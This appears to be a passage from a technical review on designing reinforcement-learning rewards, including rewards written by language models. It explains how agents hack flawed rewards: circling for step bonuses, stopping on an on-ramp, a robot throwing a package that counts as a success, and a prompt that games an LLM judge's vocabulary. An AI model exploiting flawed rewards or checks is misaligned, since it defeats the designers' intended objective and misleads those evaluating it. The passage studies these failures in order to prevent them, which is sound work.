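Their example is a driving reward that gives 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who arrives safely nine times out of ten and otherwise crashes earns $0.9\times10-0.1\times50=4$ on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the parked car. The reward's ranking of these four options agrees with the human ranking on the other five pairs, so the coefficient is $(5-1)/6\approx0.67$.

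Adding a potential-based bonus, which can't change the goal, doesn't change the coefficient as long as the behaviours start from the same state. The coefficient also doesn't depend on any learning algorithm. These properties make it useful for checking whether a reward omits something people care about. For example, a person who cares about energy could rank a gentle gait above a slightly faster, more strenuous one and immediately see whether a reward gives the same ranking.

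Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for the food-and-water grid. The practitioners picked the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time unaided and 93% of the time when they could see the coefficient. However, the ranking came from the task metric, not from a person whose preferences are hard to write down.

In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set the weights on the eight terms of a moon-landing reward. One group saw the coefficient, which measured how well their reward agreed with a researcher's choice of the better landing in each of a set of video pairs. That group's rewards produced policies that touched down on the pad 63% of the time, against 20% for the other group. The groups had only six and five members and the results varied a lot,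 but every participant had the same terms, so the difference came entirely from the weights. The coefficient didn't involve a language model.

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, used the coefficient to test rewards written by Google's language model Gemini 3. For each of the traffic, epidemic and glucose simulations that Pan and colleagues had used, they set two goals with known rewards. Gemini wrote its rewards from a description, without feedback from training. One description was the kind a careful person might write. A second, far more detailed one was written by a language model that had read the code of the true reward.

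The rewards scored 0.94 with the ordinary description and 1.00 with the detailed one when the goal was to make traffic as fast as possible. They scored 0.27 and 0.17 when the goal was to balance speed against safe distances between cars. Both descriptions covered how to trade off these objectives, but the detailed one didn't improve the score. The scores were 0.27 and 0.21 when the goal was to reduce a diabetic patient's health risks.

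*MAPL* (2026), a paper on legged robots, attributes the problem to language models' weak grasp of what reward values mean numerically. Its method asks the model to compare two attempts on each objective instead of writing a formula. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a similar method, in which Gemini first writes a short list of factors. It then reads pairs of imagined outcomes, such as few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules, and chooses the one that fits the description better. A separate calculation finds weights for the factors that agree with its choices.

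This raised the score on the patient's health risks from 0.21 to 0.84 with the same detailed description. So Gemini could judge which outcome was closer to the goal even though it couldn't write a reward with the right balance. The method didn't solve the traffic trade-off, where the score with the detailed description rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. The comparisons also came from a model, not from the patients, drivers or officials whose preferences the reward is supposed to reflect.

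## When does a language-model reward depart from the intended objective?

Gemini's rewards for traffic and diabetes had the wrong balance before any agent trained on them. Other faults appear only when an agent learns to exploit the reward. Wang and colleagues looked for such faults in nine small grid worlds from the MiniGrid collection and four simulated robot environments. In the grid worlds, the agent normally gets a reward only for finishing the task. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, wrote a function that added intermediate rewards.

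One group of agents trained on the model's first draft of the reward code, and another trained on a refined version. In each of up to three refinement rounds, the researchers briefly trained an agent on the draft, a program checked the results for known problems, and the model revised its code. Most conditions had ten training runs, each with its own generated reward. The table shows average success rates in percent for seven of the environments.

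| Task | No added reward | First draft | Refined | Hand-written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key, door, goal (8 × 8 grid) | 2.3 | 58.3 | 97.6 | 100 |
| Key in a corridor | 11.7 | 31.2 | 86.7 | 29.2 |
| Key, door, box | 0.1 | 15.8 | 24.3 | 18.9 |
| Maze with a hidden key | 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Four rooms | 27.2 | 19.9 | 23.3 | 17.7 |
| Gap in the lava | 64.4 | 38.2 | 54.4 | 63.1 |
| Arm with two joints | 65.0 | 77.0 | 73.7 | 75.4 |

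The refined rewards outperformed the hand-written ones by a large margin only in the corridor. Elsewhere the two performed about the same, or the gap was small compared with the variation between runs. In the four rooms and the lava task, agents did best on average with no added reward. On the two running robots, no generated reward reliably beat the default one.

The first drafts varied widely in quality. For the 8 × 8 grid, the spread around the average of 58.3% is so wide that most agents must have solved either nearly every episode or almost none. Wang and colleagues trained agents on each of five generated rewards for this task, using the same five random seeds. The choice of reward accounted for about 96% of the variation, so more training runs would not have fixed a bad draft.

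### How the drafts failed

Wang and colleagues use the term "reward flooding" for one of the most damaging faults. One draft for the 8 × 8 grid gave the agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent walked in circles, collected a high total and reached the goal about 5% of the time. Reaching the goal gives at most 1 point and ends the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, receiving 0.02 on every step is worth $0.02/0.01=2$ points, so in a long episode an agent that moves forward on more than half its steps does better by never finishing. Even a perfect learner would walk in circles, so the reward itself encodes the wrong objective.

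In a milder case, the reward function gave agents 0.01 per step for holding the key and 0.25 once for opening the door, so holding the key for 25 steps was worth as much as opening the door. Agents succeeded 29% of the time in the short training run. The model removed the bonus for holding the key in its first revision, and agents trained with the final version succeeded 99% of the time.

Other drafts had errors in how they used the interface. MiniGrid numbers its actions, with 0 for turning left, 1 for turning right and 2 for moving forward, but some drafts treated these numbers as directions of travel, so a bonus for "moving right" can reward an agent for turning on the spot. Some drafts also used variables that the interface didn't provide. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to guide the agent, though this doesn't change the goal.

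### Controls that weaken the debugging account

Wang and colleagues argue that reward design is better understood as debugging than as writing code in one go. They removed the feedback piece by piece to test which part mattered. The table shows success rates in percent.

| What the model received before revising | 8 × 8 grid | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Scores, a fixed list of common faults and a diagnosis of this draft | 97.6 | 86.7 |
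| Scores and the fixed list | 87.6 | 70.7 |
| Scores only | 68.6 | 11.5 |

Using the same fixed list for every draft recovers much of the gain. The remaining difference between the first two rows is too small, relative to the variation between runs, to show that the diagnosis helps.

A stricter comparison also gave the first draft's prompt the full interface description and the warnings about common faults, then refined that same draft. With Haiku, first drafts for the 8 × 8 grid rose to 79.2%. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a stronger model, they reached 99.5%, which left little room for refinement. Across three language models and two tasks, refinement produced no statistically significant gain in any of the six comparisons after correction for multiple tests. Haiku's refined rewards for the corridor scored 46.5%, below the 52.1% of its first drafts and the 86.7% in the main results.

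All the drafts written with the full description passed the interface checks, so an incomplete prompt caused part of what looked like a language model misunderstanding the goal. A simple search that probed four candidates and kept the best did at least as well as diagnosis on both tasks, with the same number of model calls and training episodes.

### False alarms

The program flagged possible reward hacking when the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20%. An agent that has just learned to pick up the key can meet both conditions while making good progress. When Wang and colleagues turned this check off, the success rate in the corridor rose from 71% to 100%, though they ran each version only three times.

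The alarm did worse on the running robots. They have no success criterion, so the program recorded a success rate of zero even though returns were around 2,000. This set off the alarm in every round, and the model responded by removing terms that had been helping. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, agents trained on the refined rewards averaged 525 points, compared with 882 for the default reward with the same number of episodes. Replacing the alarm with a check for falling returns stopped the false warnings, but the robots' running still didn't reliably improve.

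A high reward with low success is evidence of reward hacking only if the success measure is valid for the task. The same caution applies to the task metrics that guide larger searches.

### Can any imperfect reward be safe?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked what it would take to rule hacking out. They compare a proxy reward with the true reward, meaning the intended objective written as a reward function. Let $J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)$ and $J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$ be the expected returns of a policy $\pi$ under each. The proxy is hackable if there are two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ for which

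$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi')>J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)\quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi')<J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if some change of policy raises the proxy return while lowering the true return. If no such change exists, the proxy is unhackable.

The main theorem in "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means that the agent can adjust its behaviour slightly in every direction. On such a set, two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable must be equivalent. A reward is trivial if it gives every policy the same return, and two rewards are equivalent if they rank all policies in the same order. So a proxy that ranks any two policies differently from a non-trivial true reward is either hackable or trivial.

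Suppose two numbers describe a robot's behaviour, its speed $x$ and its steadiness $y$. The owner wants to maximise $x+2y$, but the proxy reward is $2x+y$, which includes both factors with the wrong weights. A robot that moves from $(4,4)$ to $(5,3)$ raises its proxy return from 12 to 13 and lowers its true return from 12 to 11. Any other mismatch in the relative weights also allows such a trade, as long as the robot can vary speed and steadiness freely.

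The restriction to open sets matters because if the only possible policies were $(1,1)$, $(3,2)$ and $(5,4)$, both rewards would rank them in the same order, and maximizing the proxy would be safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version of a second theorem by Skalse and colleagues, which covers finite sets of policies in general. Unless the policies' visit counts (how often each takes each action in each state) lie on a line, every true reward has some non-trivial, unhackable proxy that isn't equivalent to it. For example, the proxy might give two mediocre policies the same score.

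A neural network policy can change by small amounts in many directions, so the impossibility result is the more relevant one for robots. It applies equally to formulas written by experts and by language models. Adding a missing factor to a reward doesn't make it unhackable unless the weights are also correct. But the theorem doesn't measure how much damage to expect. For example, a reward that weights steadiness at 1.99 instead of 2 is hackable, but very few people would object to the resulting behavior.

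### Why more training can make things worse

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming for it. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how this develops as optimisation gets stronger. They generated small random worlds, drew pairs of rewards at random to serve as the true reward and the proxy, and optimised the proxy with increasing force. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return first rose and then fell. Because the rewards were random, this figure doesn't estimate how often a language model's reward would behave this way.

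Their explanation is geometric. A policy's return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards, and the possible combinations of frequencies form a solid with flat faces. Training moves the policy through this solid in the direction that raises the proxy return fastest. When the policy reaches a face, it has to move along that face, and the new direction may lead away from the true goal.

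The speed and steadiness example behaves the same way if the robot's effort is limited, so that $x+y$ can't exceed 10.

| Stage | Speed | Steadiness | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Robot reaches its effort limit | 6 | 4 | 16 | 14 |
| Proxy reaches its maximum | 10 | 0 | 20 | 10 |

At first the robot gets faster and steadier, and both the proxy return and the true return rise. Once it has no spare effort, it can go faster only by becoming less steady, which raises the proxy return but lowers the true return.

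Karwowski and colleagues prove that stopping early can prevent the fall in true return. The designer needs an upper limit $\theta$ on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions. Training stops when the proxy return gained per unit of movement drops below $\sin\theta$ times the length of the proxy's direction. In the example, the angle is about 37 degrees and the threshold is about 1.34. The first stage gains 2.24 per unit and the second 0.71, so training stops when the robot reaches the effort limit, with a true return of 14.

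The best possible true return is 20, with all the effort spent on steadiness, so stopping avoids the fall without finding the right goal. Stopping can also lose reward when the proxy is better than the designer feared. If the owner wanted $2x+y$, the rule would give up 4 of 20 points. In the experiments, the rule prevented every fall but lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The rule also needs a correct limit on the angle. A designer could estimate one from expert judgements of behaviour, but the rule no longer protects against a fall if the limit is too low.

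Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, a very capable agent that maximizes a fixed reward over outcomes does worse than one acting at random, unless the reward contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. With limited optimisation, a reward with only a little such information can still be useful, which they call Goldilocks' Law.

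Their argument implies a limit on what a language model's general knowledge can contribute. A model may encode a great deal about human preferences, but a reward function of 2,000 characters can contain at most 16,000 bits of that knowledge. The main theorem, however, assumes that the agent can't infer anything about the value of one outcome from the value of another, which is far from true of a robot pushing a box. An extension lets the agent generalize within groups of similar outcomes, but not between groups. The conclusion is a reason for caution about much more capable systems, but only weak evidence about today's simulated robots.

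### Rewards that work only for familiar behaviour

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, consider Skalse and colleagues' theorem too strict to separate a reasonable proxy from a bad one. In their view, designers imagine an ordinary range of behaviour and write a reward that works for it. They therefore start from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and require the proxy reward to correlate positively with the true reward in the situations that policy reaches. Hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy gets a lower true return than the base policy.

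In Pan and colleagues' traffic simulation, average speed is a good measure of traffic flow as long as everyone drives normally. It becomes a poor measure when the trained agent stops on the on-ramp, which human drivers almost never do.

Staying close to familiar behaviour therefore gives some protection. Let $\pi_0$ be the base policy, $r$ the correlation, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of each reward under the base policy. With returns expressed as an average reward per step, Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

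$$\frac{J_{\text{true}}(\pi)-J_{\text{true}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{true}}}\ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi)-J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_0)}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The quantity $\chi^2$ is large when the new policy spends much of its time in situations that the base policy rarely reaches. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the base policy spends 1% of its time in some situation. If the new policy spends 2% of its time there, the square root in the formula is about 0.06, so a proxy gain of more than about 0.06 standard deviations guarantees a gain in the true reward. If the new policy spends half its time there, the square root is about 3, and the same guarantee requires a proxy gain of more than about three standard deviations.

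Laidlaw and colleagues turned this into a training method by subtracting a $\chi^2$ penalty from the proxy return. The table shows the median true return in four simulations, where higher is better. Traffic and glucose returns are in thousands.

| Simulation | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
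| Glucose (goal: health) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

The penalty prevented reward hacking in every simulation, but in the epidemic simulation it recovered only a small part of what training on the true reward achieved. The figures also somewhat overstate what a designer could achieve, because Laidlaw and colleagues report results for the penalty strength that scored best on the true reward in each simulation, and a designer wouldn't have the true reward.

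Later papers use the same idea of a correlated proxy. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains the agent against the worst reward that still has a given correlation with the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) changes the proxy in response to feedback and proves that optimising the repaired reward does no worse than the reference policy.

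One safeguard is to keep the agent close to a base policy, but for language-model rewards the difficulty is finding one. A walking robot may come with the manufacturer's controller, but a robot lying on the floor has only random twitching to stay close to, and it has to depart from that to stand up. Qu and colleagues' LaRe has a different safeguard. It refits its decoder during training, so it can correct the reward when the agent tries something unfamiliar, which a reward written by a language model as fixed code can't do.

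### Selecting on the task metric

An agent can hack the reward it trains on, and a search over rewards can also exploit flaws in the task metric. The search keeps whichever reward leads to the best score on that metric, even if the score comes from a flaw. Eureka's search kept a reward that made the robot throw the package, because a thrown package passed the success check. The language model can propose such a reward without identifying the flaw, since only one of its many candidates has to exploit it.

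*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways a system can exploit a faulty score: adjusting a model's weights, selecting among its outputs, and revising its prompt. Language-model reward design can involve all three. Training adjusts the policy's weights to fit the reward, the search selects rewards by the metric, and the reward code and written feedback carry over from one round's prompt to the next.

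Wahi's numerical example describes selection among a model's outputs, but each output can stand for a reward together with the policy it produces. There are five possible outputs:

| Share of draws | Score | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 16% | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 3.5% | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 0.5% | 1.00 | 0.10 |

The score is roughly right for the common outputs and badly wrong for the two rarest. If the system draws $n$ outputs and keeps the one with the highest score, the chance that it keeps a given output is $F_i^n-F_{i-1}^n$, where $F_i$ is the share of draws that score no higher than output $i$, and $F_{i-1}$ is the share that score lower. Applying this to searches of different sizes gives:

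| Candidates | Average score | Average real value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| 80 | 0.94 | 0.32 |
| 400 | 0.99 | 0.14 |

Searching over eight candidates gives the best real value. With 400, the number Eureka trains per task, the selected candidate's score is almost perfect, but its real value is lower than that of a single random draw. The example is artificial, and only the first round of a Eureka search consists of independent drafts. The loss in real value also depends on how the score is flawed. If the score were the real value plus a constant, a larger search could only help.

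Even a small search does harm if the flaw affects a common output. In Wahi's second example, a worthless output makes up half of the draws and receives a score of 0.90, and the real value falls as soon as selection begins.

Revising text can have the same effect as selecting it. Wahi reports that, in a working system, a prompt change raised the share of explanations that a judge passed for quality from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at identifying defects. A system that revises its reward code using a model's written comments on videos could similarly drift towards behaviour that the model describes favourably.

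Engineers who tune rewards by hand also select among versions, but they usually try far fewer, and they watch the robot, so they can reject a thrown package even if it counts as a success. An automatic search can regain some of this protection by checking the rewards it selects with a measure not used in the search. Wahi points out that the score can keep rising after the real value has peaked, so a stopping rule based on the score alone is unreliable.

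### Reading the reward as evidence

The remedies so far limit how hard an agent pursues a reward. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) instead propose changing how the agent interprets it. Their agent treats the written reward as evidence about the designer's goal, given the environment the designer had in mind.

Let $w^*$ be the weights the designer really wants, $\tilde w$ the weights in the written reward, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. The agent assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training:

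$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi)\;\big|\;\xi\sim\pi(\cdot\mid\tilde w,\tilde M)\big]\Big)$$

Here $\xi$ is one attempt at the task, $\phi(\xi)$ lists its features, such as time spent on grass, and $\beta$ expresses how good the agent assumes the designer is at choosing weights. Given the written weights, the agent can use Bayes' rule to calculate probabilities for the intended ones.

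In one test, a designer writes a reward for a robot that crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training map has no lava, so the designer leaves it out of the reward, but the test map has some. Suppose the robot loses 1 point per step, the short route takes four steps and crosses one square of lava, and the way round takes eight steps. A robot that takes the reward literally gives lava a weight of 0 and chooses the short route, expecting to lose 4 points instead of 8. A second robot takes into account that lava weights of −10, 0 and 10 would all have led to the same behaviour in training, so the written reward gives no evidence for one over another. It plans for the worst case, in which the short route loses 14 points, and goes round.

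In the experiments, the new agent entered lava less often than the literal agent, even when it had to work from raw sensor readings with no direct way to recognise lava. Both agents did worse when they saw the terrain only through a classifier trained without lava. The classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target, which misled the literal agent. The new agent's inference relied on planning with the classifier's labels, which are a non-linear transformation of the raw readings, and this made it harder to work out what the written reward left uncertain. The caution that makes the new agent avoid lava would also make it avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the robot ask the designer when it is uncertain. Their method also requires solving a planning problem many times, and it works only if the real goal is roughly a weighted sum of the features the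 agent considers.

A reward from a search like Eureka's only partly fits the method's central assumption. The search chose the reward because training with it produced a good score on the task metric, so the inference recovers the objective that the metric measures, which may differ from the designer's. An agent using this method could still become careful on a floor that the simulator didn't include. But it would keep throwing the package, because the robot threw it during training and the metric counted that as a success.
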